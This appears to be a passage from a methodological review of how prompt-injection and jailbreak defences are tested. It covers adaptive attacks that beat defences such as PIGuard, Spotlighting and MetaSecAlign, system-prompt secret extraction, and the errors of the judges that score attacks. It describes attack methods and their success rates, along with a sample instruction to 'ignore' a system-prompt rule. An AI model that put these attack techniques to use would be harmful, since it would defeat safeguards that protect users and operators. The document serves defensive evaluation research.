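The researchers tested each defence with the attacks they thought most likely to beat it. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero, but the new rates were above 90% for most defences. MetaSecAlign's ASR rose from 2% to 96%, and the attacks on Circuit Breakers achieved every goal tried. PIGuard did best among the filters, with an ASR of 71%.

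Nasr and colleagues warn that their attack success rates are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they mostly tested each defence as its original paper did. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model printed a chosen phrase, while an attack on MetaSecAlign had to make an agent take a forbidden action. The rates of 100% for StruQ and 96% for MetaSecAlign therefore don't show which defence is better.

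The access levels also limit comparisons between models. The reinforcement-learning attack on Circuit Breakers scored its attempts partly by the probability the model gave to harmful text, so it could not run in that form against a text-only API. Full access did not guarantee a stronger attack. Against RPO, which adds an optimised prompt, the gradient attack, which needs full access, had a 96% success rate, and the reinforcement-learning attack had 98%.

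The evolutionary search gives a fairer comparison because the researchers ran it on two closed and two open-weight models with the same cap of 800 queries. They used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks. The table gives the ASR in percent for AgentDojo's fixed attack and for the adaptive search. MetaSecAlign 70B is Llama-3.3 70B with extra training against injections.

| Model | No defence, fixed | No defence, adaptive | Spotlighting, fixed | Spotlighting, adaptive | PIGuard, fixed | PIGuard, adaptive |
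|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 30 | 100 | 28 | 99 | 0 | 71 |
| GPT-5 Mini (closed) | 0 | 75 | 0 | 47 | 0 | 49 |
| Llama-3.3 70B (open) | 35 | 100 | 28 | 99 | 1 | 61 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B (open) | 5 | 96 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 64 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so it could not show whether any defence helped. The adaptive search had a baseline success rate of 75%, high enough to measure whether a defence reduced it. Adaptive attacks can therefore remove a floor effect as well as expose a weak defence.

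Against the adaptive search, Spotlighting had a defence effect of 28 points on GPT-5 Mini and almost none on the other three models. The 28 points may partly be luck, since the researchers ran each search once and found results varied a lot between runs. They also expect a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini.

PIGuard's effect was much steadier, between 26 and 39 points on all four models. The prediction interval for a new model, about 12 to 51 points, stays above zero, but it is based on only four models, two of which shared the same Llama weights before the extra training. Even with no attack under way, PIGuard cut the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. The filter can fairly be called "not robust", since it lets through 71% of attack goals, but unlike Spotlighting, it had an effect that carried across models.

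#### What the human contest measured

On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the people, because up to 500 of them could attempt a scenario and the search had a single run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

The contest is a poor measure of how well defences work. For each defence, the organisers paired a defended challenge with an undefended one, without telling participants which was which. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. This difference does not show that Spotlighting helps attackers, because the rates are shares of submissions and so depend on who chose to attempt each challenge and how often they tried. Prizes for the shortest successful attack also gave participants a reason to resubmit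 shorter versions of attacks that already worked.

### A filter that let nothing through

Nasr and colleagues left out one important group of defences, in which an agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted material. Their attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios, because an injection cannot change a plan that is already fixed. So their results do not show that adaptive attacks beat every kind of defence.

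*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested an output filter that stopped every leak, which looks like a clear success for a defence outside the model. Researchers at Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the University of Michigan put three secrets, such as an access token, into a model's system prompt. An attacking program tried to extract them by sending ten messages per round and revising them after each round. The attacker was the user, which NIST calls "direct" prompt injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the attacker and the target, with its safety filters switched off.

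The researchers tested nine configurations in more than 20,000 attacks. A bare system prompt leaked everything almost at once. Five defences lasted longer before a near-complete leak:

| Defence | Round of the near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Screening of the input | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Stated priority of system over user | 247 |
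| Security rules repeated at the end | 277 |

The other two defended configurations with an output filter used it alone or combined with all the other defences. Neither leaked anything in runs of 500 rounds. The paper reports 15,000 attacks in total but describes six runs of 5,000 each, so 15,000 is probably the number per configuration.

This result is weaker evidence than the number of attacks suggests. The filter blocked any response that contained text from the system prompt, and the scoring program counted a leak only when it found such text. A count of zero leaks was therefore close to guaranteed, however many attacks the researchers ran. A response that paraphrased or encoded a secret would have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The researchers acknowledge that exact matching misses such responses.

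The claim that every defence without the filter eventually broke also needs qualifying. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. But each secret revealed added 0.30 to an attack's score, and the highest score was 0.10, so no attack revealed a secret during the test.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the three closed models that leaked every secret, had no defence. Putting secrets in a system prompt is therefore unsafe on all three, but nobody tested whether the filter works equally well on them. The attack took 300 rounds to succeed on Claude and 10 on the others. Each model was attacked by a copy of itself, so the delay may mean that Claude is a more resistant target, a worse attacker, or both.

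The task also limits how far the result generalises. Searching for a known string should also protect passwords and keys on other models, if the search catches encoded versions. It does not suit dangerous advice, which has no fixed wording, or an assistant that may send a customer's address only to the courier, because the program would then have to check who receives the address. Narisetty and colleagues propose testing such checks on an agent's actions against an attacker who knows the rules and searches for ways round them. They say that nobody yet knows whether the checks would withstand a strong attack of this kind.

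### Fixed and adaptive attack sets

A fixed set of attacks makes models easier to compare because every model receives the same text, but that text may be a strong attack on one model and a weak one on another. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) gave each attack method the same query budget on six models. On Claude Sonnet 4, four of the five attacks carried over from other models did no better than sending the harmful request plainly. The plain request succeeded on 5% of goals, and three of the four attacks succeeded on 2%. The same four attacks succeeded on 91% to 100% of goals on Vicuna, an old open-weight model.

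A low ASR on a fixed set of attacks may also mean only that the defence recognises those attacks. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing prompt injection, found that defences which worked on one benchmark often failed on others, and that revising attacks in response to the defence raised the ASR against nearly all the defences.

An adaptive attacker avoids this but sends different text to each model. To measure a defence's effect, "the same attacks" must therefore mean the same search procedure, with the same information and budget, run from scratch on both the defended and undefended systems.

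*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive attack success rates of up to 50% on Qwen3-4B for defences that did well against fixed attacks, including PIGuard and MELON. But the adaptive attacks covered only 40 cases, compared with 420 for the fixed attacks, because running them on every case would have taken too many resources. The 40 were selected from vulnerable cases, separately for each model. The choice of cases may therefore explain part of the gap between the fixed and adaptive rates, and part of any difference in adaptive rates between models.

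Adaptive attacks can also fail to get started. *RAISED* tried one that learns from its successes, but on most combinations of model and defence it never had a success to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence for its defence, and limits its claim to fixed attacks. A tester can check for this problem by running the attack on the undefended model first. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended model is little evidence that the defence works.

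### Reporting two attack success rates

One way to resolve the dilemma is to report two ASRs for each model, each with its own undefended baseline. The first comes from an attacker that sees only text and has the same query budget for every model. The second comes from the strongest attacker the tester can build with the access each model allows.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker suited to the first number. A language model proposes an injection, is told only whether the agent carried it out, and revises it within a small budget. It needs no weights or probabilities and is not told which defence is in place. Each injection has to work across several user requests, because a real attacker who plants text in a hotel review cannot know what the reader will ask. On an agent running GPT-4o mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of AutoDojo's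 attacks. Of the five defences that had nearly eliminated the fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent remained effective against AutoDojo's.

Giving every model's attacker the same information removes the advantage of seeing probabilities or reasoning, but the attacking model will still be more capable than some targets and less capable than others. To check whether this affects the result, a tester can repeat the measurement with a stronger attacking model. If the defence effect changes greatly on some models and hardly at all on others, the first result depended on the choice of attacker. The tester should also avoid using a panel member to attack itself, as happened in the evolutionary search on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

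Testing only the common attacker also understates what people can do with downloaded weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) examined safeguards meant to stop people from retraining open-weight models for harmful use. Well-known attacks that needed no such retraining raised the ASR from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. This result also shows that the strongest attacker is not always the most elaborate, so the second number should be the highest ASR among several quite different attacks.

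Suppose a defence has an effect of 25 points on both an open-weight and a closed model against the common attacker. Against the strongest attackers, its effect is 2 points on the open model and 20 on the closed one. The tester can say that the defence helps both models about equally against text-only attackers as strong as the common one. The results against the strongest attackers describe the danger each operator faces from outsiders today. They don't show that the closed model is inherently easier to defend, because nobody attacked it with access to its weights.

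For a closed model, skilled people may be the strongest attackers available. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a contest they ran in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order to spread the effort across models, but participants could still switch between them, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. The contest now recurs, with rounds up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Repeating it keeps the attacks fresh, but the scenarios and people differ between rounds. Contest results are therefore better suited to the second number than the first.

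### Attacks developed on a panel member

Testers have to develop both fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers on some model, and that model should not be in the panel. An attack tuned on model A exploits A's particular weaknesses, so A looks more vulnerable than other models. This also distorts the measured effect of a defence. If tuning raises the attack success rate on undefended A from 30% to 60%, and the defence stops two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, its measured effect on A doubles from 20 percentage points to 40.

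How well an attack transfers depends on the model it was developed against. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on an earlier contest, found that attacks that beat resistant models tended to work on weaker ones, and that models from the same developer shared weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found some strategies that worked across several model families. They also published 95 attacks that succeeded on a Qwen model but transferred to no closed model, so a test set built from those attacks would make every closed model in a panel look safe.

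MLCommons failed to exclude Qwen2.5-7B from its jailbreak benchmark. After collecting the responses, Maple and colleagues discovered that one attack had used the model to write its prompts, and that a quantized copy was in the panel under a slightly different name. They kept both the model and the attack, and estimated how much the overlap could affect the results.

The affected attack supplied about one eleventh of the model's responses under attack. Let R be the unsafe share of all those responses, a the unsafe share for the affected attack, and r the unsafe share for the other ten attacks. Then R = (10r + a)/11. Removing the affected attack lowers the unsafe share by R − r = (a − R)/10. Since a cannot exceed 1, the reduction is at most (1 − R)/10, or 7 percentage points when R is 30%. Maple and colleagues conclude that the model's grade would not change.

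That limit covers only the attack that used Qwen2.5-7B to write prompts. MLCommons also compared settings for all the attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek-R1, and kept the settings that worked best. This could have raised Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe rate on the other ten attacks, and removing one attack would not correct for that. Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek-R1 were not in the panel, but newer models from both developers were. These could also have been at a disadvantage if they shared weaknesses with the older models, although Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both had negative Resilience Gaps.

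For the next version, MLCommons plans to check candidate models against a list of every model used to build the attacks or judge the responses. It plans to match them by their underlying weights because the name had hidden the overlap. Someone testing a defence can likewise keep the common attacker's design separate from the panel by choosing its instructions, starting attacks and settings on other models, then freezing them. The attacker may still adapt to each panel model during the test, as long as every model gets the same number of queries.

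## How a successful attack is counted

Even when every model's attacker gets the same number of queries, the tester must still decide how to turn the responses into a percentage. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and 3 of the 500 responses, each to a different request, look harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is 0.6% if the tester counts responses and 6% if the tester counts requests. It may change again if the tester picks one response per request for judging, or if another judge finds two of the three responses useless. An ASR has a definite meaning only once the tester has fixed the requests, the number of attempts at each, how responses are selected, and the judge.

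Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual version for n goals and at most K attempts per goal as

ASR = (number of goals with J(q, yₜ) = 1 on at least one attempt t ≤ K) / n

Here q is the goal, yₜ is the response to attempt t, and J is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

### Repeated attempts

If attempts on a goal are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p, then

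P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 1% of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and about 98% for 400. The chance rises only because there are more attempts.

The number of attempts also changes the measured effect of a defence. Suppose a defence lowers p from 10% to 1% on every goal:

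| Attempts per goal | ASR without, % | ASR with, % | Defence effect, points | Share of successes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 65.1 | 9.6 | 56 | 85% |
| 90 | 100.0 | 59.5 | 40 | 40% |
| 400 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 2 | 2% |

A tester could truthfully report any of these rows, so a defence needs results at several attempt budgets. The last column also shows a limit of the forecasting method described earlier, in which a defence stops a constant share of otherwise successful attacks on each model. That share can only carry over to a new model if the number of attempts is the same.

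The formula fails when attempts influence one another. An adaptive attacker learns from each refusal, so p may rise as the attack goes on. At temperature zero, repeating a prompt usually produces the same response, so extra attempts add almost nothing.

It also fails when a tester applies it to an average over goals of unequal difficulty. Suppose p averages 1% over 100 goals. If every goal has p = 1%, about 60 will be achieved within 90 attempts. If ten goals have p = 10% and the other 90 cannot be achieved, only those ten will be. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats p as unknown and describes its spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1.

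### Comparisons that answer different questions

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) often cannot support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack made under stated conditions achieves a stated kind of goal. A sound comparison requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and that each ASR estimate its own probability accurately ("measurement validity"). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it had.

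A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for Generation Exploitation, which varies the sampling settings, and 31% for GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request. But the comparison used 392 responses per goal for Generation Exploitation, with a scoring model choosing the one to be judged, and only one response per goal for GCG. With 392 independent attempts, even an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once on 98% of goals, so the two figures do not show which attack is better.

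Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much sampling settings affected results on two Llama 2 models. The ASR for a single response stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the share of goals achieved at least once in 49 responses rose with temperature. This happened because higher temperatures lowered p on many requests but raised it from practically zero to a small positive value on others.

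Sending a plain request many times can succeed nearly as often as an elaborate attack. Sending each of 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, at the very high temperature of 2.0, gave an ASR of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study reached 88% on that model with a similar number of attempts, though under a different judge. An attack that is allowed 50 attempts should therefore be compared with the plain request sent 50 times. A defence test should also use the same rule for selecting responses from the defended and undefended systems.

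Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one of several attacks works, and others use it for the success rate of the best single attack. If two attacks each work on a different half of the goals, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

Nguyen and colleagues show that changing the number of responses allowed per goal can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In their first comparison on Vicuna-7B, DeepInception, which wraps a request in fiction, was allowed one response per goal, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request was allowed up to 25. They then limited each attack to five.

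| Attack | ASR with original budgets | ASR with at most five responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 32% (1 response) | 66% |
| Rewriting | 64% (up to 25 responses) | 16% |

The rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one, so the smaller budget may not explain the whole drop. Nguyen and colleagues ran each procedure once, on 50 requests, without significance tests. Their result shows that a ranking can depend on the procedure, but not which attack is stronger.

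### What different judges accept

Two ASRs can estimate the same probability and still mislead if they are measured badly, for example with attack goals that aren't harmful. In the study of 17 jailbreaks, plain requests with no jailbreak "succeeded" 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of these requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, they considered only one a clear violation. Answering the other nine is weak evidence about a model's safety, and a defence that blocked them would cause false refusals.

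The judge is more often the problem. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 requests, and scored the results in three ways. A keyword rule counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each response a risk score. Qwen3-30B, following the rubric of the StrongREJECT benchmark, scored whether each response refused and how specific and convincing it was. The table pools results from the three attacked models.

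| Attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Rubric-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into little-used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and last under the rubric. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final responses to the translation attack merely translated the request back into English and contained neither a refusal nor any help.

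The classifier scored translation far higher than the rubric did and DeepInception far lower, so neither automatic judge is consistently stricter. The way responses were selected may explain part of the disagreement. The keyword rule counted a goal as a success if any of its responses passed, whereas the classifier received only the one response that a separate scoring model chose. The true rate may also differ from 2.7%, because nobody had checked Qwen3-30B against human labels for this task and two of the attacks also used it to write or select their prompts.

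Human labels can show which judge is wrong if the labellers have a written definition of success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models under five attack methods. An automatic judge had marked all of these responses as harmful, but the labellers agreed on only 1,437, or 22%. Four other judges then scored a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and did little better than guessing. On answers to plain requests, one of these judges was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

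These figures understate how accurate judges are in ordinary use. The sample contained only responses that one judge had already labelled harmful, so it left out the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right. It also left out any successful attacks that this judge missed, so the labels cannot be used to estimate how many there were.

### Measuring and correcting a judge's errors

A judge's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of successful attacks that it misses. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for the judge that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, used to compare closed models. The judge uses GPT-5.4-mini to score each response on compliance with the request, relevance to the attacker's goal, and the share of expected harmful details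 present. A response counts as a success only if all three scores meet their thresholds.

Five members of FAR.AI's team labelled 600 responses. They counted a response as a success only if it gave specific, usable help with the original goal, whether or not it opened with an apology. A second person labelled a fifth of the sample, and the two sets of labels agreed well (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.80). The automatic judge wrongly counted 8 of the 354 failed attacks as successes, a false positive rate of 2.3% (95% interval 1.1% to 4.4%). It missed 58 of the 246 successful attacks, a false negative rate of 23.6% (18.7% to 29.3%).

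A tester can use such rates to correct an observed ASR. If T is the true ASR and O the observed one, the judge's successes consist of the real ones it detects and the failures it wrongly flags:

O = T × (1 − FNR) + (1 − T) × FPR

Solving for T gives

T = (O − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

With FAR.AI's rates, the denominator is 1 − 0.023 − 0.236 = 0.741. An observed rate of 10% becomes 0.077/0.741 = 10.4%, and an observed rate of 40% becomes 0.377/0.741 = 50.9%. If 40% is the baseline rate and 10% is the defended rate, the correction increases the estimated effect of the defence from 30 percentage points to about 40. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that allows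 for error in the two rates as well as in the observed rate, O.

The correction is of little use when the observed ASR is close to the FPR. An observed ASR of 1% would become −1.8%, which means only that false positives could account for all the apparent successes. The correction is also unstable when the denominator is small, because dividing by it magnifies any error in O or the FPR.

#### Which responses to label

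FAR.AI's error rates illustrate the method, but other testers should not reuse them. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that attacks often succeeded against, Timm and colleagues chose 400 responses so that the judge had flagged about half. Sampling this way shifts both measured error rates. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses, of which 97 are real successes, and misses another 90 successes among the remaining 900. Its false-negative rate is 90/187, or 48%. A sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses would contain about 97 detected successes and 10 missed ones, which would give a false-negative rate of only 9%. Testers can avoid this by labelling a random sample, or by weighting each label by the number of responses it represents.

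The labels contain errors. Timm and colleagues had reviewers who saw neither verdict relabel all 84 responses on which the judge and the first label disagreed. The reviewers agreed with the judge on 18. The first labels included five successes against GPT-5.5. The judge had marked all five as failures, and the reviewers did too. Nobody rechecked the responses on which the judge and the first label agreed, so the mistakes they shared remain, and the final error rates are probably somewhat too low.

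None of 100 random responses from GPT-5.5 and 100 from Claude Opus 4.7 was a successful attack, so the judge's false-negative rate on those models is unknown. A strong defence causes the same problem because it leaves few successes to test the judge on. The tester can still estimate the success rate directly from a labelled random sample. If none of 100 responses is a success, the true rate per response is below about 3% with 95% confidence.

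### When the errors differ between conditions

If a judge has the same error rates with and without a defence, it shrinks the measured effect of the defence but cannot reverse it. Unequal error rates are more dangerous because they can make equally vulnerable systems look different, even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. On one system, it detects 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, giving an observed ASR of 60%. On the other, it detects 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, giving an observed ASR of 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite published results in which a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a lower ASR than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24% against 40%), while a ChatGPT judge reversed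 the order (64% against 36%).

A defence can change the judge's errors by changing how responses look. Circuit Breakers, for example, trains a model to produce meaningless text when it starts to comply with a harmful request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that such text may confuse judges further, but does not test any defence.

Suppose a defence leaves the true attack success rate at 40% but makes successful attacks harder for the judge to recognise, raising its false-negative rate from 23.6% to 50%. If the false-positive rate stays at 2.3%, the measured success rate is 32% without the defence and 21% with it, so the defence appears to reduce attacks by 11 points when it has no effect. Correcting both figures with the error rates measured without the defence gives 40% and 26%, which increases the false reduction to 14 points.

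Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in a comparison of two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the denominator of the correction formula was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other under the same judge. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates could make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that seemed to settle the matter. Fiedler recommends estimating the denominator separately for each model before sharing anything. He also tested a method called PPI++, which held up better in his simulations:

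estimate = H + λ × (O − C)

H is the share of successes in a human-labelled sample from the model being tested, C is the judge's rate on that sample, O is the judge's rate on the full set, and λ is a weight chosen to reduce random error. Testing a defence therefore requires human labels for responses from every model, both with and without the defence.

#### False positives over many attempts

Extra attempts give the attacker more chances to succeed and the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, it will count about 39.5% of goals as achieved after 50 attempts even when none has been. With a false positive rate of 2.3%, the figure is 69%. In practice, a judge may repeat the same mistake on the same few goals, which would keep the total lower.

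Nguyen and colleagues found that judges diverged widely when they sent each of 50 plain requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times. In their main test, with one response per request, the ASR was zero under all three judges. After 100 responses per request, it was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric-based judge. One researcher who read the responses informally estimated it at about 42%. The model did comply with some requests when they were repeated, but the keyword rule also counted incoherent text as success. A tester who allows K attempts should therefore validate the judge on the final verdict for each goal after all K attempts, as well as on single responses.

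#### Keeping the judge fixed

The developer of a judge model reached through an API may update it between the undefended run and the defended one. The tester should pin the judge's provider and dated version, and record its instructions, settings and thresholds. Saving every response and judging both conditions together, in mixed order, prevents a change in the judge from being mistaken for an effect of the defence. Judging the same small set of human-labelled responses at the start and end would reveal such a change.

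Running an open-weight judge on the tester's own hardware gives more control and avoids two problems with closed services. Timm and colleagues found that closed models often refused to rate harmful requests, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports account suspensions for submitting them. A new judge model needs new validation even if its instructions stay the same.

### Failed calls and unfinished answers

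Some calls return no response to judge, either because the provider fails or because the defence adds a second model and the slower call times out. Suppose the true ASR is 40% both with and without a defence, but 15 of 100 defended calls time out. The attack succeeds in 34 of the 85 calls that return. If the test program stores each timeout as an empty response and the judge scores it as safe, the measured ASR is 34%, and the defence appears to lower ASR by 6 percentage points when it has no effect.

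Excluding the 15 timeouts from the 100 calls gives 34/85, or 40%, which is correct here. It would be wrong if successful attacks timed out more often than unsuccessful ones, which is plausible because a full answer takes longer to generate than a refusal. The tester should retry failed calls under the same rule in both conditions. A retry after a timeout replaces the lost attempt, whereas a retry after a refusal is a new attempt and counts against the budget. If 15 calls still fail after retries, the success rate could be anywhere from 34% (if none would have succeeded) to 49% (if all would have).

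A coding scheme with six outcomes keeps these cases apart:

| Outcome | How to recognise it | Treatment in the ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines, or talks around the request without helping | Failed attack |
| Block | The service reports that a filter stopped the request or response | Failed attack, with its own count |
| Error | Timeout, rate limit, or empty response with no reason given | Retry, then report as missing |
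| Truncation | The response stops at the output limit | Success if the harmful part is already there, otherwise rerun with a higher limit |
| Incompetent answer | The model tries to comply, but the result is wrong, irrelevant or incoherent | Failed attack if success requires useful help, with its own count |
| Success | The response meets the written definition | Successful attack |

Evaluators should count blocks separately because they may come from the service instead of the model or the added defence. Blocks are hard to spot when the service returns a stock refusal as ordinary text. The judge can also fail by refusing to answer or giving an unreadable verdict. When that happens, evaluators should have the response judged again and never score it as safe by default.

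Researchers disagree most about whether to count incompetent answers as successful attacks. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* marked a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. FAR.AI's labellers required enough detail for an expert to check, but did not verify that the details were correct. Either rule can be reasonable. Willingness to help matters if a more capable model might later behave the same way, while usefulness affects how much damage an attacker could do today. This distinction does not apply to insults or threats, because the text itself is the harm.

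In a prompt injection test, the tester can often judge the result without a language model, by checking whether an email was sent or a file was deleted. The tester still needs to distinguish refusals from incompetent answers. If an agent follows the injected instruction but misspells the email address, its answer is incompetent, and counting it as a refusal would credit the defence for a failure caused by the agent's mistake.

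### Harmless requests on the same endpoints

A low defended ASR can also mean that the whole system has stopped working properly. To check for this, the tester needs to send harmless requests through the same endpoints, with and without the defence, using the same settings and during the same period as the attacks. A false refusal rate from another provider may reflect different filters or a different chat template. A rate from another model is no better a guide, since a defence can reduce one model's usefulness far more than another's.

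Evaluating a defence requires both the false refusal rate and the task completion rate, which is the share of harmless tasks that the system finishes correctly. A defence that confuses a model may cause no refusals and still ruin its answers. Attacks would then fail because the model answered incompetently, and only the task completion rate would show that ordinary users' answers had suffered as much as attackers'.

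Harmless requests also help testers check how errors are scored. In the timeout example, 15% of defended calls failed, and the apparent ASR fell from 40% to 34%. If harmless calls fail equally often, a completion rate of 80% will fall to 68%, the same proportional drop. If both rates fall together, the tester should check the error log before crediting the defence with the lower ASR. The same six outcomes can be used to score harmless requests, with the last one changed to "task completed", so that timeouts do not count as false refusals. An operator will still want to know how often the defended system times out, because each timeout leaves a user without an answer.

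## Why the same open-weight model behaves differently at different providers

Harmless requests and attacks have to go through the same endpoint because two providers of the same open-weight model can return quite different answers. In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition 32 times at each of 11 providers, with reasoning effort set to "high". *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median scores. Six providers scored 93.3%, four scored between 80% and 90%, and CompactifAI scored 36.7%.

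CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. Microsoft Azure scored 80% because it was running an old version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. That version ignored the reasoning setting, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. Microsoft updated the software, and by 20 August Azure also scored 93.3%.

Li and colleagues, several of whom work for a routing company, propose a definition of what a customer actually uses. They call it a service object:

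S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

Here v is the model variant, p the provider, π the protocol (the message format programs use to communicate with the provider), W the amount of text the endpoint accepts, C the price, L the speed, R the reliability and t the time of measurement. The definition suits customers who choose a provider by cost and speed. Someone testing a defence can usually ignore the price but needs to add the numerical precision, the chat template and any filters, which the definition does not list separately.

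### What changes between the weights and the answer

Quantization rounds a model's weights, which shifts the scores it gives to possible next tokens. In the earlier example, where the refusal token scored 1 more than the compliant one, the model started to comply 27% of the time at temperature 1. If rounding narrowed that gap to 0.5, the share would rise to 38%. Rounding could also widen the gap and make the model refuse more often.

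The chat template matters most to defences in the system prompt. Suppose a system prompt forbids the model to reveal customers' addresses, and a user tells it to ignore that rule. If the provider's template merges the two messages into one block, nothing marks the rule as having priority over the user's message. A defence that depends on that priority will be weaker, while a separate filter on the output will work as before. Epoch AI, a research organisation that benchmarks language models, named outdated templates as one possible cause of differences between providers, but did not measure their effect.

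Settings can also fail to reach the model, as the reasoning setting did at Azure. In Wang and colleagues' test of prompt defences, thinking mode roughly doubled the undefended attack success rate (ASR) of Qwen3-8B and increased the effect of the role prompt. A provider that switched modes without notice would therefore change both the baseline and the defence effect. The protocol can also affect results. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that scores on an agent benchmark differed by 23 points between its own interface and the standard chat interface that most providers copy.

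Some providers cut responses off at a shorter length than they advertise. With a reasoning model, the cutoff may come before the answer begins, leaving nothing for the judge to assess. This can make a useless defence look effective. For example, a defence might tell the model to examine every document for hidden instructions before acting. The model then writes more, so it reaches the limit more often and completes fewer attacks, even if the examination never finds anything.

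When a model in an agent calls a tool, it writes the call as text in a format it learned in training, and the provider's software parses that text into an action. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested tool use with gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints scored 22%, against 37% for a copy it ran itself. It attributes the gap to how providers parse and format calls. If an agent lost the same proportion of its calls during a prompt injection test, and each attack needed one call, an attack success rate (ASR) of 40% without the defence would be measured as 24%, and an ASR of 10% with the defence would be measured as 6%. The defence's measured effect would shrink from 30 points to 18. The measured ASR would fall further for attacks that needed several calls.

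A provider's filter can hide a defence's effect by stopping the same attacks first, but it could also exaggerate the effect. If a defence surrounds untrusted text with warnings about injected instructions, the warnings might trigger the filter, and the tester would credit the defence with the filter's block.

Most of these faults lower a model's score on an ability test, so a tester may notice them. In a defence test, they tend to make the system look safer than it is, because an empty, truncated or garbled response contains no harmful help. Li and colleagues found providers that reported failures with the status code for success, along with an empty response or an error message. A test program that checks only the status code would send these to the judge as if the model had written them.

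### How far providers differ

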